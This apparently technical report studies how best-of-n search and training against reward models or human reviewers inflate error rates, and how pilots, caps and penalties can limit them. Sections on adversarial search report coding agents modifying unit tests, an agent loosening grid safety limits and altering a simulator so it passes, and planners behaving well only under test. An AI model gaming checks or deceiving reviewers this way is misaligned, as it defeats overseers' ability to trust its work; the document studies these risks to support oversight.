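In nearly all the studies so far, somebody could find out which outputs were bad. They had a reference answer, a fuller set of tests or a larger reward model. A company whose planner is more capable than its reviewers may have none of these, so it has to extend curves from weaker planners. This relies on four premises:

- Human reviewers fail under selection in the way that reward models do.
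- The fitted curves keep their shape beyond the roughly 10 nats over which Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-*n* formula.
- Errors depend on how much the planner searches and not on how capable it is.
- The search does not aim at the reviewer's mistakes.

The premise about capability already fails when the reviewer is a fixed set of tests. The premise about aim is the hardest to check, and a forecast based on it could be wrong by almost any amount.

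### Whether people fail as reward models do

Best-of-*n* search favors plans that the reward model overrates, so a reviewer's mistakes matter mainly where they coincide with the reward model's. In the earlier noisy-score example, the top score among 1,000 drafts overstates that draft's quality by 2.29 on average. If the reviewer's errors are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of *r* with the reward model's errors, the reviewer overrates the selected plan by 2.29*r* on average. This is 0 if *r* is 0, 1.15 if *r* is 0.5, and 2.29 if *r* is 1.

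The correlation is unlikely to be zero if the reward model learned from human judgements. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make predictable errors, so the model that best predicts their verdicts also predicts their errors. The human studies also suggest a positive correlation, since reviewers approved more wrong answers after models were trained for approval, although the training setup is disputed.

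Gao and colleagues warn that results from their synthetic setup might not carry over to real labellers, because reward models correlate substantially with one another. Their proxy and gold models were all GPT-3 networks, so a proxy may have resembled its gold model more than it would resemble a person. If so, reward models and human reviewers could diverge more than the curves suggest. But the extra divergence would come from plans that the reward model scores highly and the reviewer dislikes, many of which the reviewer would reject.

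The premise is plausible about the direction of the effect, but the size depends on *r*, which a company would have to estimate from its own reviewers.

### Beyond ten nats

Forecasts for a planner that only filters its own drafts don't have to extrapolate far, because reaching 20 nats takes about 1.3 billion drafts, compared with about 60,000 for 10 nats. Training can take a policy much further. The most heavily optimized policy in Stiennon and colleagues' study was about 250 nats from its starting point.

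Over such distances, the forecast depends mostly on the choice of formula. The table compares the earlier hypothetical curve, *d*(1 − 0.25*d*), with a curve of the reinforcement-learning form, *d*(0.94 − 0.634 log *d*). I chose the constants so that the two curves agree at 4 and 10 nats.

| KL (nats) | *d* | Gold reward, quadratic form | Gold reward, logarithmic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
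| 10 | 3.2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 5.0 | −1.25 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | −15 | −5 |
| 250 | 15.8 | −47 | −13 |

Below 10 nats the curves never differ by more than about 0.25, and noisy data might not distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues found that both shapes fitted their policies about equally well. On both curves, the whole gain is gone by 16 to 20 nats. At 100 nats they differ by a factor of three, and at 250 neither is believable. They put the gold reward there at 13 and 47 standard deviations below the base policy's average, and even 13 would be far worse than the rambling but roughly accurate summaries that Stiennon and colleagues' policy wrote at that distance. The fall probably slows at some point, but neither formula predicts where.

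The curve could also change abruptly. Gao and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues that found phase transitions, or sudden changes in behaviour, in some reinforcement-learning environments. However, Gao and colleagues also saw visually similar curves in a second setting, WebGPT, where a language model answers questions using a web browser. This suggests that the rise and fall isn't peculiar to one set of prompts, but it doesn't test larger amounts of search.

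### Whether a more capable planner causes more errors

Gao and colleagues tested this premise briefly. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter policy against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy began with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but the KL at which gold reward peaked and the proxy–gold gap were almost the same for both. Repeating the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

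In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. expected the larger of their two policies to overoptimize sooner. It didn't, and after the same number of training steps it had moved less far from its starting point. One of their hypotheses is that optimization mostly reweights what the initial policy would already write, and that a larger initial policy is just a more accurate model of the human examples it learned from. However, they tested only two sizes, a factor of five apart, and say a trend might appear with more sizes.

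On the other side, Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs are more likely to pass fixed tests if a stronger model wrote them. Iyengar later replicated this on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The false-positive rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between accuracy and false-positive rate was 0.97 across 17 models, and 0.95 across ten models on a second benchmark.

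Search didn't cause this, because nobody had selected these programs for passing the tests. A likely explanation is that a weak model's wrong program tends to fail outright, while a strong model's wrong program works except in unusual cases that a short list of tests misses. A comparable factory plan would be sound in every respect a reviewer normally checks and fail only in a wet spring.

Both findings can be true, because Gao and colleagues measured how fast the gap grows as a policy moves away from its starting point, while Iyengar measured how often the checks fail at that starting point. With a more capable planner, the checks could start with a higher false-positive rate but lose reliability at the same pace as with a weaker one. Applying the weaker planner's curve to the stronger one would then get the slope roughly right but start from too low a false-positive rate.

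The error share can still fall, as it did for stronger models in Stroebl and colleagues' study, because a stronger planner also writes fewer bad plans. Suppose the reviewer approves every good plan, and the false-positive rates are those of Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o. The proportions of good drafts are hypothetical:

| Planner and project | Good drafts | False-positive rate | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
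| Weak planner, ordinary project | 10% | 1.5% | 12% |
| Strong planner, ordinary project | 90% | 31% | 3% |
| Strong planner, hard project | 10% | 31% | 74% |

If the company keeps building the same kind of factory, the stronger planner is safer even though the reviewer misses 20 times as large a share of its bad plans. But companies tend to buy a stronger planner to attempt harder projects. At these rates, the strong planner matches the weak one's 12% error share only if about 70% of its drafts are good. An error share measured on ordinary projects would therefore be much too low for a company that used its new planner to build something nobody had built before.

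### Resetting the standard for each planner

In one of Iyengar's comparisons, the effect of capability disappeared when each model had its own passing score. The comparison used 19 reward models that score answers to competition mathematics problems, and two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. With the same passing score for both versions, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate passing score for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed, and the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give.

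Raising the passing score can offset the higher scores that a stronger planner's plans receive. Suppose a weak planner's good plans score 2 on average and its bad plans score 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A passing score of 0.72 admits 90% of the good plans and 24% of the bad ones. If a stronger planner writes more polished plans and every score rises by one point, the same passing score admits 61% of the bad plans. Raising it to 1.72 brings this back to 24%, and 90% of the good plans still pass.

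But suppose the polish raises the average score of bad plans by two points and that of good plans by only one. The new passing score then admits 61% of the bad plans again. The company could raise it further, but would then reject more good plans. Resetting the passing score can correct for an equal rise in all the scores, but it can't restore the lost difference between good and bad plans.

Pass/fail tests have no passing score to adjust. Human reviewers could give a score or a probability instead of a verdict, and the company could then reset the passing score. Reviewers might even raise their standards without being told to, since someone who has read fifty polished plans probably stops being impressed by polish. But to choose the right passing score, the company needs to know which of the new planner's plans are good. Iyengar had an answer key, and a company that has already built several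 similar factories could use their results instead. It would have to start again with each new planner, however, and Iyengar concludes that the verifier's error rates need to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

If the planner is more capable than anyone available to check its work, the company may be unable to label enough plans. Resetting may also work poorly when the score is human confidence, because reviewers in the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues were often completely confident about wrong answers. I expect resetting to help with a planner that only writes better, but much less with one that has learned what its reviewers overlook.

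### Search that aims at mistakes

Manheim and Garrabrant call that second case adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their experiments because the models were too weak to do it. They thought later models could plausibly be strong enough, and warned that the scaling laws might then break down, possibly through a phase change.

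Coding agents already sometimes interfere with the checks on their work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites recent reports of agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results.

Suppose one draft in a million exploits a blind spot in the reviewer so serious that the draft always gets the top score. The best of 1,000 drafts would be such a plan 0.1% of the time, and the best of 60,000 would be one 6% of the time. A planner that knows about the blind spot can submit such a plan every time. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 drafts would not predict this, because an experimenter who stopped there would almost certainly have seen no such plan.

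Testing the planner itself may not help if it can tell a test from real use. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that some failures, such as a system deliberately appearing more aligned than it is, will first appear only at high capability. A system that understands its situation could also choose outputs that hide how much it understands. Nate Soares similarly argues in *How could we know that an AGI system will have good consequences?* that a system able to design advanced nanotechnology could probably work out when its actions have real consequences. Such a planner might behave well throughout the experiments, leaving the company with a reassuring curve. These arguments concern systems more capable than those in the curve experiments, so they are a reason to doubt the extrapolation but don't provide an estimate of how often it would fail.

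### A theorem about fixed objectives

Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem about an agent that acts without a reviewer, in the limit of very high capability. The designer assigns each possible outcome a true reward between −1 and 1, but can give the agent only a proxy for that reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning that they depend on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it. The agent learns how the world works and then acts to maximize its expected proxy reward.

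They call performance catastrophic if its expected true reward is below some threshold *V* between two reference points. The first is the best true reward an agent could expect if it chose its actions without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The second is the best true reward the designer could expect from a fully capable agent that maximizes a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. They expect this to be far lower, close to zero, because the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

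The theorem has three main conditions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another.
- How good outcomes are is independent of what the agent can bring about.

Under these conditions, the agent avoids catastrophe only if the proxy contains at least

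*D*(*V*, *ε*)/*α*

bits of information about the true reward. Here *α* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. *ε* is the expected true reward from maximizing the unrelated reward function, plus half of that reward's standard deviation. *D* is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability *V* and one that lands heads with probability *ε*.

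Suppose *V* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.01. Then *D* = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. If *α* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A human comparison between two given outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 2.3 million comparisons. If *α* is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion comparisons. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000.

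The division by *α* is needed because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If the outcomes are split at random into a thousand groups and the agent can reach only one group, a safe proxy has to be likely to rank a safe outcome first in whichever group that is. The designer therefore has to supply about 2.3 bits for each of the thousand groups, although the agent will use the information about only one.

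The size of the bound depends on *α* and *ε*. Marklund and colleagues argue for the size of both but do not measure them. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes. The bound also assumes independent rewards, which is a strong assumption because it rules out learning from similar cases. A second theorem relaxes it by letting an agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching a group, which can be much higher, so the bound can be much lower. Marklund and colleagues expect it to remain large because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. Neither theorem covers generalization between outcomes that are not very similar, which real reward models also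 do.

Weak agents are safe in this model because doing great harm takes skill. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software. An agent that makes random changes is unlikely to get even one accepted. A very capable agent rewarded for fewer outages could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

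They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy with some limited amount of optimization does better than acting without information, provided that ways of acting that look equally good beforehand don't all turn out equally good. A KL penalty for moving away from uninformed behaviour limits the optimization, so the result resembles the measured curves, in which a little KL helps and a lot does harm. But the proof shows only that a useful amount of optimization exists for a well-chosen proxy, not how much is useful for the proxy a company has.

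A reviewer would change the calculation by judging plans after the planner has discovered what is attainable, so the company wouldn't have to rank millions of outcomes that will never be possible. If one attainable plan in 100 is safe and the planner submits them in no useful order, a perfect reviewer finds a safe one after checking about 100 plans on average. But if the reviewer also approved 1% of unsafe plans, about half the approved plans would be unsafe. Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens if the designer keeps updating the objective, and whether systems that stop learning after training behave as the theorem describes. For the factory, the theorem is a good reason not to let a very capable planner act on a fixed score alone, but whether human approval is enough protection depends on how well people can judge the plans.

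### Approving a plan or trusting its planner

Yudkowsky holds that they can't judge the plans that matter most, and that approving a plan one cannot verify amounts to trusting whatever produced it. The error-share formula makes this claim precise. Let *p* be the probability, before review, that the submitted plan is good. Approval multiplies the odds that it is good by *t*/*f*, the reviewer's true-acceptance rate divided by the false-positive rate. In the earlier stress test, *p* was 60% and *t* was 90%:

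| False-positive rate | Factor by which approval raises the odds | Probability that an approved plan is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99.3% |
| 40% | 2.25 | 77% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 63% |
| 90% | 1 | 60% |

In the last row, the reviewer approves bad plans as often as good ones. Approval therefore adds no information, so the company is left with its initial 60%, which reflects only what it already believed about the planner. The disagreement is about how close *f* comes to *t* as planners become more capable.

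*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) makes an early version of the argument. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested building AI that, like Google Maps, displays plans for people to use or discard. Yudkowsky replied that such a system might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, and nobody could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. Requiring plans that people understand is not enough either. If the system chooses its explanations for their effect on the user, it may choose false ones that lead the user to do what it has scored as best.

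*AGI Ruin* generalizes this. A powerful AI considers options that people don't, and its outputs affect a world that people only partly understand. Yudkowsky argues that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI is weaker than they are in that domain. He has extreme tasks in mind, such as preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI, but most factories are far easier to check.

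The best reply is that checking a plan can be much easier than finding it. The Rubik's Cube, from Yudkowsky's own essay, is a good example. It took decades to develop a program that can solve any position in at most 20 moves, but anyone can check a solution by turning the cube. The protein example has also become weaker, since AlphaFold 2 can now predict the folded shapes of many proteins. That check relies on another AI system, but biologists can test its predictions against known structures. So reviewers can sometimes check a plan they could not have invented. How far this helps with a plan for a factory depends on how much of it follows completely known rules, as the cube does, and how much depends on soil, suppliers and people.

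This reply doesn't fully answer Soares's argument that a real plan is more like a tree than a story, because much of it consists of decisions to make later. An AI might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments and then use the results to decide what to build. There is no finished design to check, so a person who approves the proposal is trusting how the AI will think later. A company can reduce this problem by approving one stage at a time. For the factory, it could approve the soil survey now and wait for the results before approving the foundations.

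Reviewing in stages gives a planner with bad aims more chances to get something bad approved. If it makes a bad proposal at each of 20 stages, and the reviewer independently approves 10% of bad proposals, at least one passes 88% of the time. But the planner also risks exposure, since the reviewer would reject its first bad proposal 90% of the time. Staged review therefore protects a company much more if the company treats a rejection as evidence about the planner, and not only as a reason to ask for another draft.

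*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes verifying an output from verifying the process that produced it. The table shows why a company may need both. When *f* is close to *t*, the company can make approved plans safer only by raising *p*, either by learning more about how the planner works or by training it differently.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that if an agent's goal is to propose plans that a grader rates highly, a plan that fools the grader fully achieves that goal. A better grader makes such plans harder to find but doesn't remove the agent's reason to look for them. Turner would prefer an agent that cares directly about a result, such as making diamonds, because that agent has no reason to look for plans that merely persuade a grader that it will make diamonds.

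Critics reply that the difficulty returns during training. Developers have to teach the agent to value diamonds, and if their feedback is imperfect, it may learn to value something slightly different and would then search for outcomes that satisfy its own values instead of theirs. Considering only two or three plans doesn't by itself prevent this, because the risk depends on how the agent came up with them. Turner's argument is still useful for a company that trains its planner on approvals, because that setup is the most likely to produce a planner whose goal is approval. It gives less reason to worry about a planner that never learned from its reviewers.

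Others doubt that safeguards need to withstand adversarial search. In their view, if a system tries to defeat its own safeguards, its designers made an earlier mistake and should fix that instead of building stronger safeguards. An agent that wants a working factory would think about suppliers and soil because those thoughts have helped it before, but it would have no particular reason to look for flaws in its own idea of a working factory. People also plan this way, considering a few promising options instead of searching for the most convincing plan imaginable.

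Selection can find flaws without anyone wanting to find them. Best-of-*n* has no motives, and the simulated robot arm that stopped short of the drawer was not trying to deceive its reward model. A planner that searches for the plan it values most will tend to find plans it has misjudged, and these may look to it like clever ideas. A new environment may also expose flaws in its judgment that never came up in training. But the same robot-arm study included a window-opening task in which harder search kept helping, so search does not always end in exploitation. The doubters seem right that a planner with good aims is far less dangerous than one that studies its reviewers, but a company can't tell which kind it has by reading the plans.

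### Point forecast, lower bound or direction

The curves can support a point forecast with a range if the planner is like the ones tested, uses only somewhat more search, and works on the same kind of project. The company still has to label enough high-scoring plans and measure its own reviewers' accuracy.

For a much more capable planner that doesn't deliberately target the reviewer's mistakes, the curves can be used to predict only the direction of change. If the reviewer's standard stays fixed, the false-positive rate will probably rise. The error share could rise or fall. In the example, it was 3% on ordinary projects and 74% on hard ones. It is therefore wrong to treat today's error share as a minimum for future planners.

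A more capable planner that prefers bad plans can get them past the same reviewers at least as often as the weaker planner's search did, because it can submit the same plans. In the stress test, the weaker planner's search succeeded 35% to 40% of the time. This lower bound no longer holds if the reviewers improve or get better tools, and there is no matching upper limit below 100%. Estimating how likely the planner is to prefer bad plans requires separate evidence about the planner.

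## Limiting search and testing the forecast

A company can replace many of the assumed numbers in a forecast with measured ones by running a labelled pilot. The company gives the planner trial projects, lets it search as it would in real use, and investigates the resulting plans thoroughly enough to find out which are bad. The results can show how much search to allow, but they will show very little if the company labels the wrong plans.

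### Estimating a whole curve from one batch

*WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021) predicts how well best-of-*n* would do at many values of *n* from a single batch of *N* outputs. Applied to the factory, the method starts by ranking *N* drafts for one project by proxy score and labelling each 1 if it is bad and 0 if it is good.

Now imagine picking *n* of the *N* drafts at random. The *i*-th lowest draft wins only if it is in the group and the other *n* − 1 all come from the *i* − 1 drafts below it. Writing C(*N*, *n*) for the number of ways to choose *n* drafts from *N*, the estimate is

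error share = sum over *i* from *n* to *N* of [C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1) / C(*N*, *n*)] × (label of the *i*-th lowest draft).

Suppose only the lowest- and highest-scoring of five drafts are bad. For *n* = 2, the weights from lowest to highest are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the estimated error share is 40%. For *n* = 3, they are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the estimate is 60%. For *n* = 5, all the weight is on the top draft, and the estimate is 100%.

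The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many batches is correct, but the estimate from one batch can be far off. The highest-scoring draft always has weight *n*/*N*. With 1,000 drafts and *n* = 100, the 43 highest-scoring drafts have 99% of the weight, so the company can score all 1,000 by machine and investigate only those 43. The estimate is about as precise as one from 19 equally weighted labels.

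Nakano and colleagues scored the selected answers with a second reward model, trained on separate data, instead of human labels. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to *n* = 64. The researchers expected it to overestimate those preferences for much larger *n*, because a large enough search would also select answers that the second model scored too highly. A company that replaces investigation with a second reward model has the same problem.

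### Which plans to label, and how many

The best of 1,000 drafts falls, on average, at about the top 0.1% of the planner's output, so a random sample of 1,000 labelled drafts contains about one plan like it. The labels in the pilot should therefore cover plans picked by the same selection rule as in real use. If the planner chooses among approved plans in real use, it should do so in the pilot too.

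A pilot that finds no bad plans only puts an upper limit on how common they are. If a proportion *p* of selected plans are bad, the chance of finding none in *m* checks is (1 − *p*)ᵐ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*m*. After 100 checks with no bad plans, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of selected plans are bad. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks with no bad plans, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

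These checks should come from different projects. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied best-of-*n* on benchmark questions. At *n* = 64, differences between questions accounted for about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer was correct. A company would probably learn much less from investigating ten plans for one factory than from investigating one plan for each of ten factories.

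The company needs fewer labels if it goes through each project's drafts in the order the planner wrote them and labels only those that score higher than every earlier draft. The selected plan changes only at these drafts. If no scores tie, the *k*-th draft is one of them with probability 1/*k*, so for a project with 1,000 drafts, the company needs only about 7.5 labels on average to learn whether the selected plan was bad at each *n* up to 1,000.

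A test of the forecast should hold out the largest *n*. For example, it could use the results at 10 and 100 drafts to predict the error share at 1,000, and only then look at the labels for 1,000. If the prediction is wrong, that is a reason not to forecast for 10,000.

Finally, the company should label new plans whenever the planner changes. Iyengar tried to predict how many software issues a pool of 175 coding systems would collectively solve. When the pilot contained only a few of the oldest systems, every forecasting method predicted far too few solved issues, because the later systems were much stronger.

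### How well pilots forecast

The table collects Iyengar's forecast errors, some of them mentioned earlier. Each figure is the average miss in the success rate beyond the pilot, in percentage points:

| Task and selection rule | Largest *n* | Iyengar's formula | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Competition code, real tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
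| Short programs, basic tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Software issues, patches above a passing score | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Software issues, top-scored patch | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

In these tests, the formula did worse than the alternative only under the top-score rule, which best-of-*n* uses. A miss of two or three percentage points is also serious if the company can tolerate an error share of only 5%.

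Pilots were more useful for choosing between options than for predicting absolute results. On mathematics with the simulated verifier, the largest prediction error among the options averaged 11.1 points. But the option chosen by Iyengar's method was only 0.54 points below the best one, because most of the error affected every option alike. So a forecaster may use a pilot to find the best amount of search fairly reliably and still misjudge whether the error share at that amount is acceptable.

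Choosing a limit from a noisy curve is also a form of search, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse too. Suppose the true error share is 5% at each of 20 possible limits, and the company tests each limit on a separate set of 100 plans. The lowest measured error share will average only 1.4%. The effect is smaller, but still present, when the tests share drafts. Ordinary confidence intervals, calculated for each limit separately, don't account for choosing the best result.

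Sarkar and Baichoo measured how many answers it takes to build a confidence band that covers the whole curve at once, so it stays valid whichever point someone picks afterwards. For 100 questions and every *n* up to 64, 6,400 answers were enough for an unbiased estimate of each point. Keeping the error at every *n* within about 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would have taken 192,000 answers with a standard method. Theirs took 79,133, within 0.6% of the number they had predicted. Most of this reduction came from returning to the same questions, which removes the variation between them. A company planning new factories can't reduce its sample this way, because its future projects won't be the ones in the pilot.

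They also prove that any valid method must generate at least about 58,000 drafts on average to guarantee an estimate of the curve up to *n* = 1,000 that is accurate to within one percentage point. Smaller pilots can miss rare drafts that affect larger searches. For example, suppose a bad draft that always gets the top score occurs once in 33,000 draws. It would win about 3% of searches over 1,000 drafts, but most pilots with a few thousand drafts would not include one.

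### Capping the number of drafts

The simplest limit is a cap on *n*. If a kind of plan makes up a proportion *q* of the planner's independent drafts, the probability that best-of-*n* selects one is at most *nq*, whatever the reward model. This protection fails if the planner learns to write such plans more often, as in the earlier blind-spot example.

Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that best-of-*n*, even with the best possible cap on *n*, can be suboptimal when the aim is a high average true reward, and they proposed a more cautious rule. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how much this matters. They measure success by the win rate, the chance that the selected output is truly better than an ordinary one from the base policy, and the reward model's error by how often it misorders two ordinary outputs. With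 these measures, they prove that best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among all methods that use only sampled outputs and their scores.

The result matters for an error share, which also measures how often something goes wrong rather than how badly. If every plan is either good or bad, average reward and win rate rank methods the same way, and Huang and colleagues had already found that a well-tuned best-of-*n* is optimal in that case. Their criticism is more relevant to a company that fears one ruinous factory more than several mediocre ones.

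Optimality here is little evidence that a large search is safe. Sriraman and Block's bound on the loss includes a term that grows as *n* times the reward model's pairwise error. If the model misorders 1% of pairs, that term reaches 100% by *n* = 100, and the bound no longer limits the loss.

They propose a variant whose error term stops growing. The planner writes any number of drafts, then picks one at random from the top 1/*M* by score. Any one kind of plan is then at most about *M* times as common among the picked plans as among ordinary drafts. In the earlier example with score bins, this rule with *M* = 10 kept the error share before review at 13%. The company still has to choose *M*, so it needs a pilot for this rule as much as for a cap.

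If the company takes the first approved plan, it can stop searching there. In Iyengar's simulations, stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate as using the full budget and cost 5% to 25% less.

### Limiting how far training goes

A cap on drafts does little to restrain a planner that has already learned from approvals, but the company can limit KL divergence instead. Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations to compare a couple of KL budgets for their largest model and stopped its training at about 12 nats. Because those evaluations were noisy and expensive, they used them sparingly and relied on the results to help set budgets for two smaller models, which they stopped at 6.8 and 10.5 nats.

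Under the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, doubling the number of relevant comparisons behind the reward model would justify raising the search budget by only 0.69 nats. The law doesn't give a starting budget, so the company would first have to run experiments to find one that works. Marklund and colleagues also don't show where the limit is, though they prove that a useful one exists.

### Stopping when the scores look dangerous

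Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule for best-of-*n* that needs no labels. As drafts arrive, a program fits two overlapping normal distributions to their scores. It treats the distribution with the higher average as the good drafts and the other as the bad ones. If the supposedly bad scores are more spread out, the program estimates *n*\*, the number of drafts at which the best bad draft scores as high as the best good one, and stops the search once the planner has written that many. It never stops before 32 drafts, because the approximation is poor for smaller searches.

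The reported results are for a reward model that led best-of-*n* to choose wrong answers particularly often. On problems where large searches lowered accuracy, the rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-*n* and used far fewer drafts. Where accuracy kept rising as the search grew, the rule did not improve it.

The rule limits damage but doesn't find the best stopping point. In the earlier example, stopping at *n*\* would give an error share of about 31%, compared with 24% at the best point and 49% at 1,000 drafts. The rule could fail worse if the bad plans score higher on average, because the program would then treat them as the good ones. Reviewers' blind spots could produce such scores if the reward model was trained on those reviewers' judgments.

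### Penalising unfamiliar plans

Pessimistic selection keeps the number of drafts the same but changes which one is chosen. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the score of any output that looks unusual. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical outputs. The network does this badly on unfamiliar outputs, so its error serves as the penalty. Calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the output again.

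They tested three ways of choosing among up to 512 answers from a small language model. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any *n*, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Benchmark | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
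| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the fall in accuracy on GSM8K, and it helped on the other benchmarks even though the network was trained only on GSM8K. But on the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. The reward model was evidently unreliable on those two, so these results don't show how much a penalty would add to a good one. In a separate GSM8K test, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 72.5% with a weak penalty to about 80% to 81% with stronger ones.

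Part of the penalty's benefit came from favoring answers in the usual format. In one example, a long wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first out of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. A factory plan with an unrealistic but ordinary-looking delivery date would get little or no penalty, while a sound plan with an unusual design might get a large one.

Pessimism can therefore miss good drafts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared best-of-*n* with a cautious rule that picks each answer with probability proportional to its score. As *n* rose to 1,024, best-of-*n* often improved and then got worse, while the cautious rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The paper's method adjusts its level of caution for each question, using less when scores near the maximum are rare and more when many answers score near it. It reached higher peaks than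 the cautious rule without the later decline seen in best-of-*n*.

That adjustment requires estimating how the highest scores are distributed, which is unreliable with fewer than 50 drafts. It can also go wrong when the scores form several clusters, as they might if some drafts exploit a blind spot. A more basic problem, according to Yano and colleagues, is that the combined scores don't show whether the highest ones belong to good or bad answers. A company should therefore pilot a pessimistic rule on its own projects before relying on it.

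### Choosing a cap for the factory planner

Suppose the company will tolerate an error share of 10% among approved plans. It takes 200 past projects, runs the planner on each with caps of 10, 100 and 1,000 drafts, and sends the top-scored plan to a reviewer each time. It then investigates every approved plan. The hypothetical results below match the earlier example with score bins and a reviewer who approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones:

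| Cap | Plans approved | Bad plans among them | Observed error share | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 157 | 6 | 3.8% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 140 | 12 | 8.6% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 124 | 16 | 12.9% | 21% |

Each upper limit has 98.3% confidence, so all three hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence. This lets the company choose a cap after seeing the results.

With a cap of 100 drafts, the true error share could be as high as 15%, although the observed share looks acceptable. The company should therefore set the cap at 10. If it wants to allow 30 drafts, it should test that cap on new projects, because the pilot does not establish that the error share changes smoothly between 10 and 100.

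The held-out result at 1,000 drafts is encouraging for the forecasting method, but it doesn't justify a higher cap on drafts. The error share rose by 4.8 points between 10 and 100 drafts, and extending that trend for another tenfold increase predicts 13.4%, close to the observed 12.9%.

A smaller cap wouldn't necessarily be safer. With a single draft, the error share in this example is 15%, because the score hasn't been used to filter out obviously bad plans. If the company could tolerate only 2%, none of the tested caps would be acceptable, and it would need better reviewers or a better planner.

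The pilot also has to be large. With 50 projects, about 39 plans would pass at a cap of 10, and one bad plan among them would push the upper limit above 10%. Few companies have 200 comparable factories. A company with fewer could use smaller decisions with known outcomes, such as past choices of supplier, but this assumes that its reviewers make similar mistakes on whole plans.

Suppose the company retrains the planner on these approvals. If retraining raises the reviewer's odds of approving a bad plan by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7, as in the earlier stress test, the expected error share at a cap of 10 rises from about 4% to between 7% and 8%. That is still below 10%, but the 8.5% upper limit no longer applies, so the company should run the pilot again before it uses the retrained planner.
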